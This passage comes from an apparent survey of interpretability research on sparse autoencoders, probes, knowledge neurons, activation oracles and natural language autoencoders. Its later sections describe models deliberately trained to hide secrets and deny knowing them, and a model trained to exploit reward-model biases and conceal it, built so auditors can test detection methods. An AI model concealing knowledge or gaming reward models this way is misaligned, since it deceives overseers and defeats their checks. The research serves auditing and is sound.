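Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments test whether classifiers are more robust when they depend on only a few concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. If they aren't more robust, even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. The DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that a large gap suggests either that SAEs failed to find it or that it isn't a single concept in the model.

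Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to Marks's proposal. They asked a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the less relevant ones. This raised the score on changed inputs in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but these gains were far smaller than the original drop in score. The "living room" feature was clearly relevant but did not respond to French, and selecting features by label could not have changed that.

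Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) concludes that the prediction of better generalisation "by and large seems to have been false". It still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

Plain probes are not always more robust than SAE features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On the passages used for training, plain probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best SAE features about 0.8. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. Some SAE features did well on questions about the ages of celebrities, where the plain probe did badly. Good features existed for every type of question, but a search on the training passages selected different ones. Part of the practical difficulty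 is therefore that choosing the right feature requires labeled examples of the inputs that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that superposition makes both plain probes and SAEs fail on new combinations of concepts. A small example shows how this can happen to a probe. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and two concepts are active at a time. A researcher trains a probe to detect the first concept using only two combinations, the first and second concepts, which give the activation (1, 1), and the second and third, which give (−1, 0). The probe scores an activation by subtracting the midpoint of these two points, (0, 0.5), and taking the dot product with the direction between them, (2, 1). A positive score means the first concept is present. When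 the first and third concepts occur together, the activation is (0, −1) and the score is (0, −1.5)·(2, 1) = −1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as absent.

Someone who knew the three directions could avoid this mistake, because adding the first and third is the only way to get (0, −1) from two concepts with positive weights. An SAE is supposed to learn such directions. In experiments on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that its learned directions were substantially wrong. When they replaced the SAE's quick encoder with a careful search for the best few features on each input, the search recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true directions but not with the learned ones. These results fit the low recovery rates that Korznikov and colleagues found in their own artificial data.

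If this diagnosis is right, better dictionaries could still make feature-based forecasts robust. Some results from real models are encouraging. On a standard probing benchmark, the careful search with a separately learned dictionary beat a common type of SAE on all eight Gemma 2 2B datasets. In the much smaller Pythia 70M, it also beat probes on the raw activations. But classical dictionary-learning methods, which outperformed SAEs on small artificial problems, broke down as the number of concepts grew. A large language model presumably has far more concepts than any of those problems.

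## Where internal signals and the model's answers disagree

If SAE dictionaries leave out some concepts, a model should sometimes answer correctly about a concept for which nobody can find a feature. Researchers can also decode a correct answer from a model's internal signals while the model keeps giving a wrong one. Both mismatches are evidence about how closely features track what a model knows.

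### London boroughs without a feature

In 2024, Anthropic published SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and checked how completely they covered families of related concepts. The model could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. Failing to find a feature for a borough therefore didn't show that the model lacked knowledge of it.

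To check whether the model had a feature for a concept, the researchers gave it a phrase naming the concept and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude wrote a label for each, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. This method would miss a feature that ranked below fifth or had a poor label, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, larger dictionaries had features for more concepts, and concepts that were more common in the training text were more likely to have one. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its share of the text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever activate. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features ever activated, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears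 once in a billion tokens would need about a billion active features for the same chance. The SAEs and the model were trained on similar text, so it is unclear whether the limit comes from the SAEs' training data or the model's.

Larger dictionaries don't use all their extra features on new concepts. Of three dictionaries, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies a related problem, that some features may have several dimensions. If a model represents years along a curve, for example, an SAE needs many separate directions to approximate the curve. The SAE might then keep adding directions for a few such curves while rare concepts remain uncovered.

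Chance can also affect whether a feature appears. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, compares features from different training runs. With a suitable SAE design, the similarity between runs reached about 0.80 on a language model's activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Consistency depended on how often a feature occurs, so a rarely mentioned borough might well have a feature in one run but not in the next.

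A concept without its own feature may still be present in the activations. The Anthropic researchers point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Both labels would be correct, but a search for a "New York City" feature would find nothing.

### Ranking every plausible answer

Probes like Orgad and colleagues' suggest that a model can contain information its answers don't express. But a probe that flags wrong answers may only be detecting uncertainty, and a model can encode that an answer is wrong without encoding the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether the right answer to a question ranks above the wrong ones.

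Their definition of knowledge depends on a scoring method S, which gives a number to each plausible answer to a question q:

K_q(S) = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

The sum runs over Ω, the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã, and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. K is the average of K_q over all wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge of n facts if an internal score T, which may use activations, satisfies

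(1/n) Σ K(T) > max (1/n) Σ K(S) + Δ

The maximum is over all external scores S, which may use only the model's output probabilities. The margin Δ rules out insignificant differences.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six answers from Gemma 2 9B's candidate list.

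| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and only the probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight. K is like AUC-ROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. Every comparison is between answers to the same question, so detecting that a question is easy or its subject is famous doesn't raise a method's score.

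### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues ran the full test on about 1,700 questions with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors because such answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, which a larger model from another family graded. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it. They used only one wording per question, so the results don't show whether the rankings would change if the questions were rephrased.

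The internal score came from a linear probe that reads the activation after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. It beat every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The average relative gap was 40%, which would, for example, raise K from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the probability that the model judges an answer correct when asked, and Llama's gap was small because this score already performed well.

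In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The samples for a question about a spouse contained more than 200 different answers on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. Counting only cases where the model's probability of producing the reference answer was also below 1% lowers the figure from 9% to 7.2%.

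In practice, a probe can't choose the reference answer if it isn't among the model's samples. Letting the probe choose from 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the reference answer.

### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

The probe was trained on correct answers, but it is unlikely to have supplied the knowledge itself by memorising them, because Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For marriages, they also removed pairs that would have revealed a test answer in reverse. Weights learned from other people's marriages can't contain the name of a new person's spouse. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions also made little difference, as one would expect if the probe was learning something general.

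They also tried to stop the probe from learning which questions are easy for the model. They trained it only on questions the model had answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave when its sampling was made more random. The probe could still learn that the answers the model gives most often tend to be right. But it would then give low scores to answers the model never produces, so this can't explain the 9%.

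General cues in the text are harder to rule out. "Volvo Buses" shares a word with the question, and the study has no baseline that uses only the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows why such a baseline matters. A probe that chose among four finished answers picked a correct one for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a correct one for 35. Most groups included at least one answer with no readable result, and avoiding it was often enough to pick a correct one. Short names offer fewer such cues than full answers, but probably still some.

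A model's output probabilities may also contain information missing from its final answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model's answer is wrong or expresses uncertainty, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates, which researchers can read from the output probabilities without a probe.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of them did, and the other half differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe, tested on argument structures it hadn't seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC-ROC of 0.964.

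Most of this information had reached the output. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, the model answers "yes" whenever the margin, the "yes" score minus the "no" score, is positive. Suppose the margins are 5.1 and 4.8 for two valid conclusions and 4.2 and 3.9 for two invalid ones. Both valid conclusions have higher margins than the invalid ones, but the model answers "yes" to all four. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer right. In the real data, the margin alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.887, and fitting one new cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins towards zero.

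| Task and model | Model's answers | Margin (AUC-ROC) | Probe (AUC-ROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion parameters | Always "yes" | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Short paths on a grid, 0.6 billion | Always "yes" | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Longer paths on a grid, 0.6 billion | Always "yes" | 0.538 | 0.581 |

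On the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew. The largest model's lower accuracy came mostly from 113 responses that contained neither "yes" nor "no". A probe still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, so some of the probe's success came from conclusions that sound implausible by themselves. The grid task, in which the model checks where an ant ends up after a few moves, has no such cue. There the probe's advantage was larger on short paths, at 0.118.

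Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. That describes their own tasks well, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found. Moving the cut-off is equivalent to adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question, which leaves their order unchanged, so K stays the same. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also beat their best external score, which is very similar to the yes–no margin. The difference may lie in the tasks, because Villuri and colleagues' logic puzzles supply everything the model needs in the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' questions require facts learned in training, such as the name of a person's spouse.

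The strongest reservation about hidden knowledge is that the probe uses the activation after the model has processed the candidate answer, so it measures whether the model can recognise an answer, which may be easier than recalling it. The same contrast appeared when models failed to name a word from its definition but picked it correctly from four options. Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They also leave out related facts, such as whether a model that ranks Paris first as France's capital also places Paris in France. Their probe shows that a correct ranking can be decoded from the activation, but they don't test whether the model uses it.

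### Knowledge neurons

Other research looks for facts in the model's weights. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard account of how a model recalls a fact. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model gathers information about Merkel at the last token of her name. Attention carries the relation, "mother tongue", to later positions, and the MLP layers help retrieve "German".

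In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed that particular MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, are responsible for particular facts. They identified these neurons by looking for ones that mattered across paraphrases of the same fact. Early critics pointed out that removing a fact's neurons cut the probability of the correct answer by only about 40%, and saw little evidence that the neurons served only that fact.

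In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge neurons with SAE features in two Gemma 2 models. For each fact, they removed the most relevant units and measured the relative drop in the answer's probability. They also gave each unit a simulation score similar to the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 XL's neurons.

| Units removed | Fall in probability (2B / 9B model) | Simulation score (2B / 9B model) |
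|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% / 84% | 0.63 / 0.59 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 42% / 55% | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Features of the MLP's activations | 73% / 78% | 0.58 / 0.64 |
| Knowledge neurons | 45% / 43% | 0.18 / 0.13 |

All three kinds of features had much higher simulation scores than neurons. Removing features also lowered the answer's probability more than removing neurons did, except that features taken after attention had a slightly smaller effect in the 2B model. The comparison in the first row is uneven because removing one feature of the residual stream can remove the contributions of many neurons in earlier layers. Features of the MLP's own activations are a fairer comparison, and they still had a much larger effect than neurons. When Chen and colleagues removed a feature, they also replaced the activation with the SAE's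 reconstruction, so reconstruction errors could account for some of the drop in probability.

Neurons may still be useful units despite these results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. Neurons may score low partly because of how researchers choose and describe them, as the improvement from the 2023 labels to Goodfire's recent ones also suggests.

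The best recent evidence for localised knowledge concerns people and places rather than single facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. They gave the model several prompts about each of 200 popular entities and ranked every MLP neuron by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

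where z is the neuron's activation at the end of the name, measured relative to ordinary prompts. For 99% of the entities in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. The top neuron for Barack Obama was usually the same when the researchers misspelled or rephrased the name.

Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. An effect of this kind appeared for 131 of the 200 neurons. The researchers then replaced names with "X", gave that position an average entity's activation and switched on one neuron. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, switching on the named entity's neuron put a correct first token among the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for another entity's neuron.

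Multiplying by −3 reverses the neuron's contribution and triples its size, which is a much stronger edit than removing it. The researchers also tuned the strength of the second edit for each entity, which may have inflated the success rate. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

A neuron can control recall about Obama without containing the facts about him. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers to memorise random facts. The subjects' embeddings stored the facts, and the MLP learned to select whichever attribute the prompt asked for. Given suitable new subject embeddings, the unchanged MLP retrieved entirely new facts. Disabling that MLP would presumably destroy recall, which might wrongly suggest that it had stored the facts. The "John" neuron in Llama is similarly ambiguous, since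 it supplies the name without determining which person it refers to.

### Several routes to the same fact

Editing a model's weights can change its answers about a fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that these edits often work best in different places from the ones that standard methods identify as storing the fact. If those methods had found where the fact is stored, researchers would expect edits to work best there.

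Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer an explanation. They looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German". They passed each chosen layer's output straight to the next chosen layer, and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt with "Bill Gates" as the subject, for which the answer is "English". If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers on that prompt.

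They applied this to 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A typical path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding. The paths usually ended early, on average around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. For most facts, no single layer was enough, but most layers weren't needed. An edit may therefore succeed by disrupting a necessary step, even if the fact isn't stored there.

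When the researchers then let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of the facts, the first part of one path also worked with the last part of the other.

The paths are sets of layers, so they don't have human-readable labels. Hochman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may not use the alternatives in normal operation. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* provides evidence from a different kind of question, where the answer depends on a date.

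The 2026 paper found two parallel routes by which information about the date affects the answer. Both routes helped in 73–82% of the cases where at least one did. Together, the routes accounted for 69–90% of the date's total effect.

Redundancy of this kind is another reason not to conclude from a failed intervention that the model doesn't use a feature.

### What a missing feature can show

How much a missing feature reveals depends on how often the search misses concepts that the model knows. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a model knows a certain borough, and suppose that boroughs it doesn't know never have features. If the dictionary misses 40% of known boroughs, finding no feature changes the probability to

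(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.78

The researcher should still think the model probably knows the borough. The same result would lower the probability to 0.31 if the dictionary missed only 5% of the concepts the model knows, but would leave it at about 0.90 if the dictionary missed 95%, as might happen for very rare concepts. Researchers rarely know the miss rate, but they can estimate it from similar concepts that the model demonstrably knows, as the Anthropic study did with boroughs.

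A dictionary's reconstruction error is a poor substitute for this estimate. When researchers swapped concepts in Claude, the small J-space part of a concept accounted for most of the effect. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of an activation and still leave out the part that determines the answer.

A search can also fail when the category is wrong. In *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found no strong set of neurons for the relation between products and the companies that make them, because the category was too mixed. When they narrowed it to cars and their makers, removing the neurons they found had a substantially stronger effect.

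Other readouts have the same weakness. Hochman and colleagues took activations from the layers on each path and inserted them into a separate prompt meant to make the model write out the entity's name. This recovered the full name at some step for only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen, although all these paths led to the right fact. The model could evidently get from "Angela Merkel" to "German" without passing through a state from which this method could recover her name.

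A negative result is more informative when the same method has succeeded on a similar problem. Villuri and colleagues' probe found a moderate signal when the ant made two or three moves and almost none when it made four to six. Its success on the shorter paths makes it less likely that the probe was unsuited to the task, and the model's output also showed almost no sign of the answer on the longer paths. The model had probably mostly failed to work out where the ant was, though it might still hold some of that information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

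## Models with planted secrets as a test with a known answer

When a method that reads a model's activations fails to find a piece of information, the failure is easier to interpret if researchers planted that information. They train the model to learn a particular word, fact or goal but keep it out of its answers, then test whether the method can recover it. Because the model uses the planted information, a failed search means the method could not decode it.

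### A secret word, a hidden instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models with planted secrets. In the first, each model plays the party game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. In the second, each model answers questions about health or lifestyle as if the user were always a woman (or always a man), and denies knowing the user's gender. In the third, a model receives an instruction in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing the instruction.

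Before looking inside the models, the researchers checked that each had learned its secret. They asked each Taboo model for hints about a word of its choice, to see whether it would pick the secret one. They gave the gender models two-option questions whose correct answer depends on the user's gender. The original models scored at or near chance on such tasks, and the trained ones did about as well as a model with the secret in its prompt. Gekhman and colleagues had no comparable check for the answers that their probe ranked first but the model never gave.

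A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess each secret from a conversation, with or without readings from the model's activations. Some readings came from the logit lens and others from SAE features. To pick informative features, the researchers used

score(f) = (average activation of f) × log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active half the time scores 1.4, while one with an average of 0.5 that is active once in a thousand tokens scores 3.5. Without the second factor, features that are active almost everywhere would crowd out the rest.

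On ordinary prompts, both kinds of reading usually helped the auditor. The same readings from the original model didn't help and sometimes misled the auditor, so the useful signal came from the planted secret. Base64 was a partial exception because the original Llama model could already decode some of it. Lists of words helped more than feature descriptions, which tend to be broader than a single word. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of secret-word models, also got slightly better results from the logit lens. It suggests that the lens is naturally suited to single-token secrets.

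Prompts that directly demanded the secret were harder, because a model can refuse without using the secret. So although researchers know what the model learned, they don't know whether a particular activation contains it. If a method finds nothing in that activation, the result may be correct.

The most effective method overall was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, without looking at its internals. This revealed the gender and the hidden instruction more than 90% of the time. It worked less well on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that one English token.

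### Why planted knowledge may be easier to find

Training a model on a narrow topic can leave traces of that topic in its activations, even when the model is processing unrelated text. In a first version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secrets and made the interpretability methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret data.

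Planted secrets are still somewhat artificial. Each secret came from a single round of training and affects much of what the model does in its setting. A model learns ordinary facts among millions of others, over several stages of training, and may store them in a more distributed way. Recovery rates on planted secrets therefore probably overstate how well the same methods would recover ordinary knowledge, although suppressing the secret word may make it harder to find than a fact the model can state openly.

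### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A lens or an SAE produces words and labels that someone still has to interpret. An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in sentences or answer questions about them.

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trains a verbalizer on questions with known answers. The researchers start a prompt with an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, and add an ordinary question like "What color is the sky?" Another language model writes questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. The researchers save the target model's activations at layer 15 and insert them into the first layer of a second copy of the model, the decoder. They then ask the decoder a question such as "How will the assistant speak?" and train it to answer "Like a pirate".

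If the decoder always received the activations for the pirate instruction, it could learn to copy the words from them. Some training examples therefore include only the activations for the user's question. These still contain some information about the instruction, because attention has carried that information forward.

To test the decoder, the researchers secretly instructed a model to play one of 25 scientists. The decoder read only the activations for the user's messages, and GPT-4 then picked a scientist based on the decoder's answers. This method identified the correct scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than giving GPT-4 the full conversation, including the model's replies. On an easier list of famous people and characters, the advantage was 2.7 points. However, the secret instruction was in the model's context, so the decoder may have succeeded by recovering that earlier text.

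Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a much broader mixture. It contains 64,000 LatentQA examples, 336,000 yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment or truth, and 600,000 examples in which the oracle has to predict the words before or after the place an activation came from. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own vector h at a placeholder token:

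h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 10), then ‖h‖ is 5 and the result is (3, 9). A v of (0, 1000) would give the same result, so activations from different layers all enter at the same strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, then applied them to the secret-keeping versions, whose secrets were absent from the oracles' training data. They asked each oracle one direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" They tried two wordings on separate validation prompts and used the better one. The table compares the results with the rates Cywiński and colleagues measured.

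| Secret | Activation Oracle | Best result from a lens, SAE or similar tool | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% | No better than the oracle |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% | Over 90% |
| User's gender (guessing gives 50%) | 97% | Lower than the oracle | Over 90%, but no better than the oracle |

The results for the secret word depend heavily on which activations the oracle receives. Those in the table use activations from the whole prompt. Using only the activation from the marker that opens the assistant's turn worked noticeably better, raising the rate from 4.4% to 21.6% for an oracle trained only on LatentQA examples. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have no obvious way to tell which choice was better.

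Oracles also answer when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were right. The filter kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases, but 94.3% of those answers were right.

Part of the problem on yes-or-no questions is a misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no", as it was for the small model that judged every conclusion valid. Oracles based on Qwen models often answer "no" to everything. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores had an AUC-ROC of 0.83.

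### Turning an activation into text and back

LatentQA and Activation Oracles need training examples with known answers, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions for activations in general. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this with a round trip. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Both start as copies of the target model, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

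FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Training has two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages and summarises what a model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor learns the reverse, which gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to h. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time, and the FVE eventually reaches 0.6–0.8. Some early runs without the first stage produced garbled text even as the FVE rose, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a readable description.

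The planted secret in the main test was a motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent, which could talk to the model and use various tools, succeeded if it established that the model had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

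According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the research, agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the target model's motive in 12–15% of runs without access to its training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The descriptions also depended on the layer. Those from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

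SAEs did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which SAEs helped agents win only when the SAEs' training text included the invented documents. With the missing London boroughs, it was unclear whether the gaps came from the SAE or the model. In the earlier experiment, the model had the knowledge in both cases, and whether a useful feature appeared depended on the SAE's training data.

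A recovery rate should also be compared with a false-alarm rate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) planted different words in copies of a model and searched the descriptions of every copy for each word. Most words seldom appeared in descriptions of copies with a different planted word, but for one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of such descriptions. A high recovery rate for "book" would therefore be much weaker evidence than the same rate for a word with fewer false alarms.

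Without a planted secret, researchers can't count errors reliably. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't call a description false even if it says that a baking recipe is about dogs, because nobody can rule out that the description reflects something the model computed.

### When the verbalizer supplies the answer

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to studies of this kind. A verbalizer might only be recovering the text the target model read, or it might be answering from its own knowledge, since it is also a language model.

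The first questions came from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has or which sport an athlete plays. A LatentQA decoder reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question. The same Llama model also scored 0.64 when given the text and the question but no activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave a higher score than the decoder (0.68 against 0.61). Patchscopes, an older method that inserts an activation into a model without special training, scored 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral. A model could reach any of these scores without information from inside the target model.

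The verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether activations contain enough information to rebuild it. They trained a model to reproduce a passage from its layer-15 activations. Given the activations for every token, the model recovered "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" except for a capital letter. Given a single activation, one version produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". An ordinary Llama model that answered the questions from the full reconstructions averaged 0.64, the same as the LatentQA decoder.

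To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented 72 people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained target models, but not the verbalizers, on thousands of biographies and interviews about these people. In the first version of the data, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. In the second, they shuffled the attributes, and he comes from France. In the third, both the names and the attributes are fantasy words, such as Gravos Brixuna from Veloria. The target then read only "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the attributes.

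The LatentQA decoder named the right country for 72% of people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third. The table shows its scores for the target model trained on shuffled attributes, measured against both the planted answers and the original answers that fit the names. The last two columns are for fantasy names.

| Attribute | Shuffled: planted answer | Shuffled: original answer | Fantasy: target's own recall | Fantasy: decoder |
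|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The decoder almost always gave Mohammad Aziz and the others the country their names suggest, even though the target had learned a different one. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder was using its own knowledge. That is plausible, but the shuffled data don't quite prove it. The target started from the same kind of Llama model and presumably still associated Aziz's name with Pakistan, so the decoder may have been reading an association that the new training hadn't erased from the target.

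The reverse mismatch, in which Li and colleagues taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer and used an ordinary Llama model that had never seen them as the target, is better evidence. A verbalizer that faithfully read the target should score zero. The LatentQA decoder scored between 0.12 and 0.45 on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a short list of fantasy words, especially for Patchscopes, which gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. But the fantasy words must still have come from the verbalizer, because the target had never learned them.

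The zeros for fantasy names are harder to interpret. The target could recall most of the facts when prompted for them, but "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention food or sport, and the facts may not have reached the activations the decoder read. In a larger fantasy set with at most ten values per attribute, Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on the facts about some people, then tested it on others. The decoder scored 0.15–0.33, and a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations scored 0.18–0.38. The low probe scores suggest that these activations contained little of the planted knowledge in an easily readable form.

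### Verbalizers that share the target's knowledge

If the verbalizer is an exact copy of the target model, anything it supplies from memory is something the target also learned. This largely avoids crediting the target with another model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the information was in the activation or that the target was using it at that moment.

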